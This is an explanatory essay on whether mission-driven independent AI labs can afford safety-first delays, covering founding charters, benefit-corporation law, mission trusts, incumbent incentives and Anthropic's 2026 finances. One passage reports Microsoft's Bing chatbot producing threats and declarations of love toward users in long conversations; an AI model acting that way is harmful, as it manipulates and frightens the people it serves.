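# Can mission-driven independent AI labs afford to put safety first?

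## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. Some frontier labs belong to large technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also have older, profitable businesses. These companies are the field's incumbents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent labs because neither is a division of a larger technology company and each relies on its own revenue and outside investment. Their independence is limited because their investors include incumbents. Martin Cid Magazine notes that Amazon and Google each committed billions to Anthropic.

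Both independent labs began with a declared public purpose. Their founders have argued that this purpose, together with an unusual legal structure, lets them be more careful than an ordinary company could be. This care includes testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, checking whether it stays within the limits its developers set, and withholding it if the results are bad. All of this takes time, and rivals keep selling their products in the meantime. People therefore disagree about whether such a lab can afford to put safety first, and whether it can do so any more easily than Google can.

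OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, an organization that has no owners and must spend what it takes in on its stated purpose. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm that could accept investors' money. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law-review article on OpenAI and Anthropic, that the nonprofit kept control and that there was a cap on what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI has since restructured, and its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a company called OpenAI Group PBC. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company with shareholders. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 19, 2026.

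### What the founders claimed

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a research group "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that nobody could tell when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Donors had pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Much of the argument depends on this, because a group with that much money and low expenses doesn't need customers. The phrase about financial return also appeared in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 through 2019 (Fortune, 2026).

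This first version hardly mentions safety. The word does not appear in the announcement now on OpenAI's website, though *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) includes a copy posted on the day, in which the founders wanted AI distributed as evenly "as is possible safely". Caution became prominent in the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018. By then the company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared a late race to AGI that would leave no time for precautions, so it promised that if another careful project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Typically, this would apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

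This promise could be very expensive for a company to keep, and OpenAI's newer statement of principles leaves it out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter also set up a possible conflict between OpenAI's mission and its need for money. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI wrote, and in the next sentence it expected to need "substantial resources". It added that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The 2015 founders had counted on not needing much money, but the plan OpenAI set out three years later required a great deal of it.

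Anthropic's founders began from that second position. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that safety research has to use the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. The research therefore needs an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off this creates. It wanted to avoid speeding the arrival of dangerous technology without being so cautious that the most careful researchers worked only with systems far behind the frontier.

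The company's legal purpose is shorter and vaguer. Willison (2026) compared copies of its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under state law. In 2021, Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced the closing words with "for the long term benefit of humanity". In both wordings, the only word that calls for caution is "responsibly", which the stated purpose does not define.

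Anthropic's chief executive published the newest version of the argument within a few days of the stock market listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practices spread to others through the market. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the press. If he is right, a company's caution improves its hiring and reputation, which makes up for part of what it loses by being careful. He concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

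### The five premises

Understanding the argument requires two terms, equity and fiduciary duty. Equity is ownership of a company in the form of shares. Each share gives its holder a claim on future profits and usually a vote. AI companies sell shares to investors and give them to employees as part of their pay. Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and its shareholders or, in a charity, toward its purpose. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so far above what the directors' advisers estimated the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

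A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business.

With these terms the argument comes down to five premises:

1. The lab has no older business to protect.
2. It has enough money to absorb a delay.
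3. The law permits its directors to forgo profit for the sake of safety.
4. People bound to the mission control the company, and investors cannot overrule them.
5. Its staff insist on caution, and the company cannot do without its staff.

The founders never listed the premises in this way, and they left the point about older businesses mostly implicit. The argument also depends on some premises more than others. If the law forbids caution or the money runs out, it fails even if the other premises hold. Control and staff pressure can partly substitute for each other. A determined board could hold back a model that employees want to ship, and employees whom the company cannot replace could force a reluctant board to wait. The absence of an older business is supposed to explain why an independent lab would do what Google would not, but a lab that has an older business might still manage to be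 careful.

None of the five matters much when safety is profitable. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* maintained that in most daily decisions public benefit and commercial success do not conflict and often reinforce each other. That may well be true, but an incumbent will also do what is both safe and profitable, without a special charter. Anthropic based its case for its structure on "the potential for extreme events", when being first to market might conflict with being careful. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

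### Allowed, able, willing

"Afford" has three senses in this debate, and people on both sides switch between them. A lab may be *allowed* to put safety first, meaning no court would punish its directors for it. It may be *able* to, meaning it can pay its bills through the resulting delay and still have a business afterward. And it may be *willing* to, meaning its decision-makers would choose the delay knowing what the lab would lose.

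Only one of the argument's premises concerns whether a lab is legally allowed to put safety first. In an ordinary corporation, as Anthropic explained in its account of the Trust, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, so every means of holding directors accountable favors shareholders' financial interests. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives a board what Anthropic called "legal latitude" to weigh harm to outsiders when it decides, for example, whether to release a system. Anthropic said this latitude was not enough, because a PBC's directors still do not answer to the public. Weiss doubts that PBC status gives directors much additional permission, because directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion to favor safety if they can plausibly link it to long-term value. If Weiss is right, the premise is true but does little to distinguish Anthropic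 from Google, whose directors have much the same freedom.

Having money and having no older business both affect whether a lab is able to put safety first, but the two premises are in tension. An incumbent may fear that a reckless AI product will damage its older business, or may rush out a hasty one to defend it. An independent lab faces neither pressure, but it also lacks the income from an older business that pays an incumbent's bills while a model is delayed. It has to find that money elsewhere, and by late 2026 Anthropic had found a lot of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration for its share sale, put its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The listing and a private sale of shares then brought in about $107 billion more, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity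 first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Reserves on that scale could carry a company through a delay of some months, but they fall far short of the computing commitments, which Anthropic can meet only if customers or investors keep supplying money.

A lab also needs more than money to be able to put safety first. By the founders' own reasoning, a safety-minded lab is useful only near the frontier, so it has to consider how far behind a delay would leave it, as well as the sales it would lose. Even a rich lab could be unable to wait very long without falling too far behind to be useful.

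A lab's willingness to put safety first depends on who makes the decisions and who can put pressure on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed a body with a mission above a public benefit corporation, according to a Fortune (2026) article on a paper by Fried and Reiter about the two structures. That body is the Foundation at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Fried and Reiter call people in such a position mission guardians. Investors do not appoint them, and they can override investors for the sake of the mission.

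The premise about staff dates from OpenAI's early days, when a page on its website described its 60 researchers and engineers as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". Those opportunities have since grown. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity at the time of the listing, according to NPR. Such a stake need not change anyone's convictions, but the employees whom the argument relies on to demand a delay would now lose money if that delay hurt the share price.

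The premises about control and staff can work against each other. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a dispute arose over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralize the Trust's control.

Weiss's most damaging point is that willingness also depends on ability. Formal control is one kind of power in a young company, but whoever supplies the capital, computing power or key knowledge has another. So even guardians who want exactly what the public wants, and have all the legal power they need, may give way to profit-seeking investors if the company would otherwise fail, since a failed company can't protect anyone.

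### The rival thesis

Many critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that a lab that depends on its models' revenue and its investors' patience is least able to withstand delays.

Suppose that Google and an independent lab each find something worrying in a finished model and hold it back for six months. Google still earns money from advertising. The independent lab has only its older models to sell, and customers drift toward newer ones elsewhere while it continues to pay for computing. Its position relative to competitors also affects the price at which it can next raise money and the value of the shares it uses to pay its staff. On this view, the independent lab lacks the financial protection that an older business provides during a delay.

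The thesis can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for argument's sake that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine. He objects that AI companies are racing for market share and investors' cash, and that in this setting any emerging technology "bends toward money". He points out that Anthropic, which warns about this race, is currently winning it. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the company's *Core views*, found almost no discussion of incentives in that document. Matuschak wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organization itself would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist "needs extended justification".

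Some of the best evidence for the rival thesis comes from Anthropic's own leadership. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* it had loosened its safety rules because it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration documents to mean that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, the same process whose speed worries Amodei.

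The rival thesis is incomplete as a comparison, though, because it shows that an incumbent is better able to wait but leaves open whether it would want to. Google printed the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, but, as Ortutay notes, the words had no legal force, and critics have accused the company of abandoning them. An incumbent could easily be more able to delay than an independent lab but less willing. Which of them is more careful in practice would then depend on how much a given delay would harm the company. If the harm is modest, willingness matters more, and a lab with mission guardians and worried staff should do better. If the delay threatens the company's survival or its place at the frontier, money matters more, and the incumbent has the advantage.

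Amodei's own proposals follow roughly this line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, regardless of what others did. He wrote that limiting the speed of AI progress would need coordination across the industry and then between governments. By November, he reported some first voluntary steps toward the rest of his plan. NPR reports that on the day of the listing he promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

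## Does having no older business to protect make caution easier?

An older business changes what a company gains by launching a new product and what it loses by waiting. Economists have studied this effect since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist's reward for an invention with a newcomer's. They were studying who would innovate, not dangerous products, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding when to release an AI model.

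### How an old profit affects a launch

Economists call Arrow's finding the replacement effect. A firm that already earns a profit in a market gains less from a new product than an entrant does, because some of the new sales only replace old ones. In the survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) describes the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm would earn with the new product minus the profit it would earn without it.

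Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from a search engine, and both it and an entrant could launch a chatbot. With invented numbers, their yearly profits might look like this:

| What happens | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches first | 110 | 0 |
| The entrant launches first | 60 | 40 |

If the entrant is nowhere near ready, the incumbent gets 110 by launching and 100 by waiting, so it gains only 10 by launching, while the entrant would gain 40. The incumbent therefore has less reason to hurry and could decide to wait over a fairly small worry about the chatbot.

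Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave the standard reply in 1982. Once a rival is about to launch, the incumbent can no longer count on keeping its 100. If it waits, it ends up with 60, so its gain from launching first is now 110 minus 60, or 50. Its incentive to release the chatbot is five times as large as before, and larger than the entrant's, even though the chatbot is no better or safer.

That last result depends on the numbers. The incumbent has more to gain than the entrant, 50 against 40, because competition reduces total profit. The two firms would earn 100 between them, while the incumbent alone would earn 110. If chatbots enlarged the market so much that the entrant could earn 55 while the incumbent kept 60, the entrant would again have more to gain. Jennifer Reinganum added another condition in 1983 for cases where nobody knows who will succeed first. The incumbent can then be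 the more eager of the two only if the new product doesn't take over the whole old market.

Suppose releasing the chatbot before the tests are finished would cost the incumbent 30, on average, in lawsuits and lost trust. If no rival is near, the incumbent finishes the tests, because an early release would gain it only 10. If a rival is about to launch, the gain rises to 50, so it releases the chatbot early. An entrant with little reputation might expect to lose only 5, and would launch early in both cases.

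This weakens the case that independent labs find caution easier. An older business gives a company reason to wait while no rival threatens it, and reason to hurry once one does. An independent lab has neither reason. The entrant's 40 is also its only income, whereas an incumbent that waits and loses the race still has 60. The table leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue. Having no older business gives a lab no reason to count that harm, so the reason has to come from its mission, and the people in charge have to value that mission more than the 40 they would give up.

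### Before and after ChatGPT

Google behaved much like the incumbent in the example. It had a conversational language model, LaMDA, and in August 2022 it began offering consumers a limited version through a test app, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had more than a million users within five days. At a company meeting in December, Google employees asked whether they had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Google worried that the system would give plausible but badly wrong answers, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

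Google also had its search business to consider. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search, but they understood why the company hesitated. Google might be liable if a single answer was harmful or plagiarized. A single answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, which is a nearly textbook example of the replacement effect.

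Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success. By January 2023 it had declared a "code red" over launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. The New York Times reported both, along with a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. According to Fortune (2023), an internal memo asked one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". The result was a chatbot named Bard. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) recounts how Google botched a demonstration of Bard in February and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell. In March, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google launched it anyway, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York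 Times report reprinted by Communications Today.

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, explained the change much as Gilbert and Newbery would have. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it didn't have a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. After ChatGPT, she said, "they might think it's a threat to their core business". The timing supports her explanation, because Google faced new competition in those few months but its technology had hardly changed. However, Google was also cutting 12,000 jobs as technology shares fell, which gave its managers a separate reason to want new products.

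Meta had its own reasons to be cautious. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said its chatbot BlenderBot, released three months before ChatGPT, was boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarizing science, after three days of criticism. Its compliance staff also checked new products against a 2011 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, on how Meta handles users' data. A start-up has no such agreement. After ChatGPT's release, Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals.

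Microsoft was as large as Google and moved first, but in search it was closer to the entrant in the table, because its search engine, Bing, had a small share of the market. It had little advertising revenue to lose and could take a great deal from Google. According to Communications Today, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology into Bing. In long conversations the chatbot soon produced threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Years earlier, in 2016, Microsoft had pulled another chatbot, Tay, within a day because of its racist posts. That failure made the industry wary for years, but it did not stop Microsoft from trying to take business from Google.

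OpenAI, which set all this off, was an independent lab with a public mission and no older business. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents, so it could "get away with this for now". OpenAI's defenders reply that releasing a system to the public, after reducing the predictable risks, is the only way to learn what harm it does. If they are right, early release is a kind of caution and Google's restraint was a mistake. Anthropic, which had no older business either, chose not to release an early version of Claude in 2022. Since the two labs made opposite choices, having no older business to protect doesn't by itself explain either decision.

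The kind of risk the incumbents were careful about also matters. Google's staff complained that the company shelved products for fear of bad publicity, for example if a model showed bias. That fear protects the public from errors that would embarrass the company, but much less from a model that could help someone build a weapon, if the danger is hard to see and the blame hard to assign. The independents' founders said they would add concern about those dangers.

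### DeepMind's attempt to become independent inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014. DeepMind's founders believed that no single company should control the most powerful AI, and its managers spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure within Google. One idea was to use a nonprofit's legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting DeepMind a separate structure. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, now describes Google DeepMind as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

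For most of that time DeepMind, unlike independent labs, had a rich parent that covered its losses while it did research with little to sell, so it could be patient. But the parent also made the decisions, and DeepMind could not get a legal right to refuse it. DeepMind had to ask its owner for permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could write their missions into their founding documents and choose investors who would accept those missions.

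So the strongest argument for independence here is about control, which has little to do with lacking an older business. Google's refusal suggests that it wanted to keep authority over DeepMind's work, but nobody knows whether an autonomous DeepMind would have released its models more slowly.

### Who has more to lose in 2026?

The incumbents did not return to their earlier restraint. By 2024 Google was putting AI-written answers in its search results. Its head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that occasional mistakes would not stop the company from adding features, but she promised to test extensively and take "thoughtful risks", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta was releasing new models in the summer of 2026 alongside OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

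Their newsletter also describes two slower releases, both from independents. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed, then opened it to the public on July 9. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their use in cyberattacks. The United States government asked for OpenAI's limit and directed Anthropic's, so the two cases offer little evidence of what either lab would have chosen on its own, or of whether independents are more careful.

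Companies' formal safety rules have also become more alike. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all published frameworks comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A fine of that size would be negligible for either Google or Anthropic.

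An incumbent still has more to lose from a bad release. It has a brand that covers many products, regulators who already watch it, and customers who could take other business away. A small company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of an enormous lawsuit deters it less. These are good reasons to expect more care from an incumbent, as long as customers, courts or regulators would notice the danger.

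The independent's advantage is harder to find than it was in 2022, because OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer entrants. Each now has sales of its existing models to protect. Some of the revenue from a new Claude replaces what the previous one would have earned, just as a chatbot would have replaced some of Google's search advertising. Arrow's reasoning then suggests that a lab well ahead of its rivals loses fairly little revenue by waiting. If a rival is about to release something better, Gilbert and Newbery's reply applies instead, and the lab has to hurry to keep its customers.

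An independent lab has no conflict between a chatbot and a search engine. This can simplify its decisions, and it may help staff who want to delay a model, since no other division is demanding a launch. But the lab faces at least as much pressure from rivals selling the same kind of product as a company with an older business does.

### Safe Superintelligence, a lab with nothing to sell

One company has tried to avoid that pressure by staying out of the market. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. SSI has no older business to protect and no current one, and it set out to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people. On its website, it promises a business model that keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It calls its plan a "straight shot", which means, according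 to the technology site i-SCOOP, that it will not release intermediate models to bring in revenue. Hetzner (2024) noted when the company launched that its founders had not made clear how they would cover their costs or earn a return for investors.

SSI offered to remove one reason for haste, the need to release a product before a competitor does, but it never promised to go slowly. On the same web page, it says it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

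In November 2025 Sutskever defended the finances of this plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals. But he argued that the rivals spend heavily on running finished models for customers, and on salespeople and engineers who build product features. After those costs, the difference in research money is "a lot smaller". Patel answered with public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the larger labs divide their computing power among many projects. His argument has some force, because a lab without customers gives up income but also avoids large expenses. It works best while the research is cheap, and he agreed that building the very best system takes much more computing power.

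Asked if a straight shot to superintelligence was still SSI's plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". Staying out of the market spares a lab the "rat race" and its difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he thought people could not grasp what powerful AI would mean until they saw it working. He had come to place more importance on releasing AI in steps and ahead of time. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found the failures and fixed them. If that holds for AI, a lab that releases nothing misses some of the evidence it needs to make its system safe. Sutskever said that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first. He expected the answer to how SSI would make money to "reveal itself".

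By the summer of 2026 the company had started to look more like its competitors. On July 27 it announced a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would multiply its computing power by ten within a year. It still had no product or revenue, although investors valued it at $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total funding at $7 billion and its staff at more than 50. Globes put Nvidia's share at about $5 billion. Added to the $3 billion SSI already had in 2025, that exceeds the $7 billion total, so at least one of these figures is rough. Some investors, who include Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch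 its first language model by early the following week. There seems to have been no news of a launch by early December.

SSI's record supports part of the premise. Investors have paid for more than two years of research without a product, and the company stayed independent when Meta tried to buy it in 2025, though Meta then hired away Daniel Gross, its co-founder and chief executive. But a lab with no customers depends entirely on investors, and SSI's have apparently begun to ask for what customers would. SSI also has no public model, so outsiders cannot compare its safety with that of Claude or Gemini. The company has shown that a lab can put off commercial pressure for a while, but it has not yet had to choose between releasing a finished product and testing it further.

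### Do company comparisons settle it?

Published comparisons show no clear divide between independent labs and incumbents. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%; neither is a division of a larger company. The median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Legal structure doesn't divide the two groups any more clearly. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI, the original maker of Grok, became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, while it was still an independent company, yet went on claiming the status in court. With only twelve companies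 scored, one unusual lab can change its group's average, and Anthropic is unusual in several ways. Its founders, the trust that elects directors, the staff who joined because of AI risk, or the many business customers who care about reliability could each explain its score. A fair test would need labs that were alike in all these ways and differed only in having an older business, and no such labs exist.

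## What does delay cost an independent lab, and can it pay?

An independent lab has no older business to pay its bills during a delay, so it has to rely on sales of its current models, savings, or investors' money. Until 2026, outsiders had to judge how much of each a lab had mostly from leaks. That changed for Anthropic, one of the two main independents, when it listed on the stock market, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to publish its accounts.

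### What the two labs earn and owe

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) allows a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's third quarters. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from press reports. Anthropic also counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

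| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. OpenAI's margin means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's "adjusted" margin leaves out pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. With those included, Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It told investors that the main causes were $2.0 billion in donation charges and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings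 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's savings are much larger than these quarterly sums. Before the listing, it held $131 billion, most of the $141 billion it had ever raised, by Mowshowitz's count, and its business had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year. The listing raised more than first reported because the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This brought its total to roughly $250 billion.

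It has also promised to spend far more than that. By November 10, its purchase and lease contracts, nearly all for computing, totaled $900.9 billion, about $100 billion more than Mowshowitz had counted two weeks earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule: $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

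OpenAI has less room to delay. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 but has since run adjusted losses of more than $10 billion a quarter. 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, says that OpenAI sought at least $30 billion more in the autumn, then cut its target to at most $20 billion when AI shares fell. The first $11 billion arrived in early November, enough to cover about one quarter's loss. OpenAI had also put off its own listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A lab in that position can afford a delay only while investors are willing to fund it, and that willingness can change for reasons unrelated to the lab.

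### The price of one quarter

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in the autumn of 2026 and holds it back for three months of extra tests. Its older models stay on sale, so the company keeps its existing revenue but loses some of its growth. Assume that:

- revenue would otherwise have grown by another 47% in the next quarter;
- the delay halves that growth, to 23.5%;
- costs stay the same, because the staff and the computers still have to be paid for.

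With the delay, Anthropic's revenue would rise from $17.0 billion to $20.9 billion instead of $24.9 billion. The lost $4.0 billion is enough to eliminate the quarter's adjusted profit if the margin would otherwise have stayed at 15%. But Anthropic could cover the loss many times over, because it is less than 2% of the company's cash.

Halving the growth rate is a guess, but recent experience suggests that it is reasonable. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's were improving. A lab that sells an old model while its rivals sell new ones would be in a similar position. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by more than $5 billion during the slowdown. By the measure Rijo quotes from the prospectus, customers who had already been paying a year earlier were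 spending about nine times as much. Customers like these give a lab some protection during a short delay.

Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue, taking in $12.5 billion instead of $15 billion. That is less than Anthropic would lose, but it would add to a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion.

However, the delay costs more than one quarter's lost sales. If growth then returns to normal, the lab grows from a lower level, and its revenue stays 16% below what it would have been until it catches up. So the delay also has to be compared with the growth Anthropic needs to pay for its contracts.

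### When slower growth becomes unaffordable

Anthropic has $451.6 billion in contract payments due by the end of 2030. If it pays them from revenue rather than savings, and spends a third of its revenue on everything the contracts don't cover, such as staff and sales, it needs about $677 billion of revenue in the 17 quarters from October 2026 to December 2030. Short-term computing alone takes nearly a third of revenue today, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity.

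If Anthropic's revenue reaches $24.9 billion next quarter, it has to grow by about 5.6% a quarter after that to reach the target, or 24% a year. If the delay holds revenue to $20.9 billion, it has to grow by about 7.5% a quarter, or 34% a year. Both rates are far below the company's present pace. Even if growth were 23.5% a quarter for a whole year, revenue could then stay almost flat until 2031 and still meet the target.

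Growth that stays low from the start has a very different effect. The next table uses the same assumptions but applies one growth rate to the whole period.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Left for the contracts | Gap to fill from savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $683 billion | $456 billion | none |
| 5% | $460 billion | $307 billion | $145 billion |
| 0% | $288 billion | $192 billion | $259 billion |
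| −5% | $187 billion | $125 billion | $327 billion |

With no growth, Anthropic would use up its $250 billion just before the end of 2030 and still owe about $449 billion for the years after that. If revenue fell by 5% a quarter, it would run out much sooner. The lab can therefore afford the one-time loss from a single delay while its business keeps growing, but it can't afford a lasting slowdown. It signed its contracts expecting growth, and the payments rise even if it doesn't gain customers.

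These sums are rough, and some contract terms would make a delay easier to afford. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so late delivery would postpone the bills (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic rents data centers from SpaceX, the maker of Grok, and either company can end that deal with 90 days' notice, according to Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal*. But price competition could make it hard to keep revenue even flat. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

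Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the same problem at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said that a lab has to order computing power years before it knows what it will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Planning this way leaves a financial reserve that helps the company pay for delays it chooses for safety. But the same reserve also has to cover weak demand, and a lab could easily face both at once.

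How much technical ground a lab loses depends on what it delays, and money can't fully replace that ground. If the lab delays only a model's public release, it can still use the model in its own research, so it may lose customers but little technical ground. If it stops training as well, its rivals catch up. The faster the field moves, the more ground a lab loses during a pause of a given length. In its November prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the point its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as AI dramatically speeding up progress. If that happens, a three-month pause could set a lab back further in 2027 than it did in 2026, even if the financial cost stays the same.

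### How financiers gain leverage

Even when a lab has plenty of money, its suppliers and investors can influence how it spends that money, even without votes. Anthropic's contracts, which it had to publish with its registration, contain several examples of the informal power that Weiss describes.

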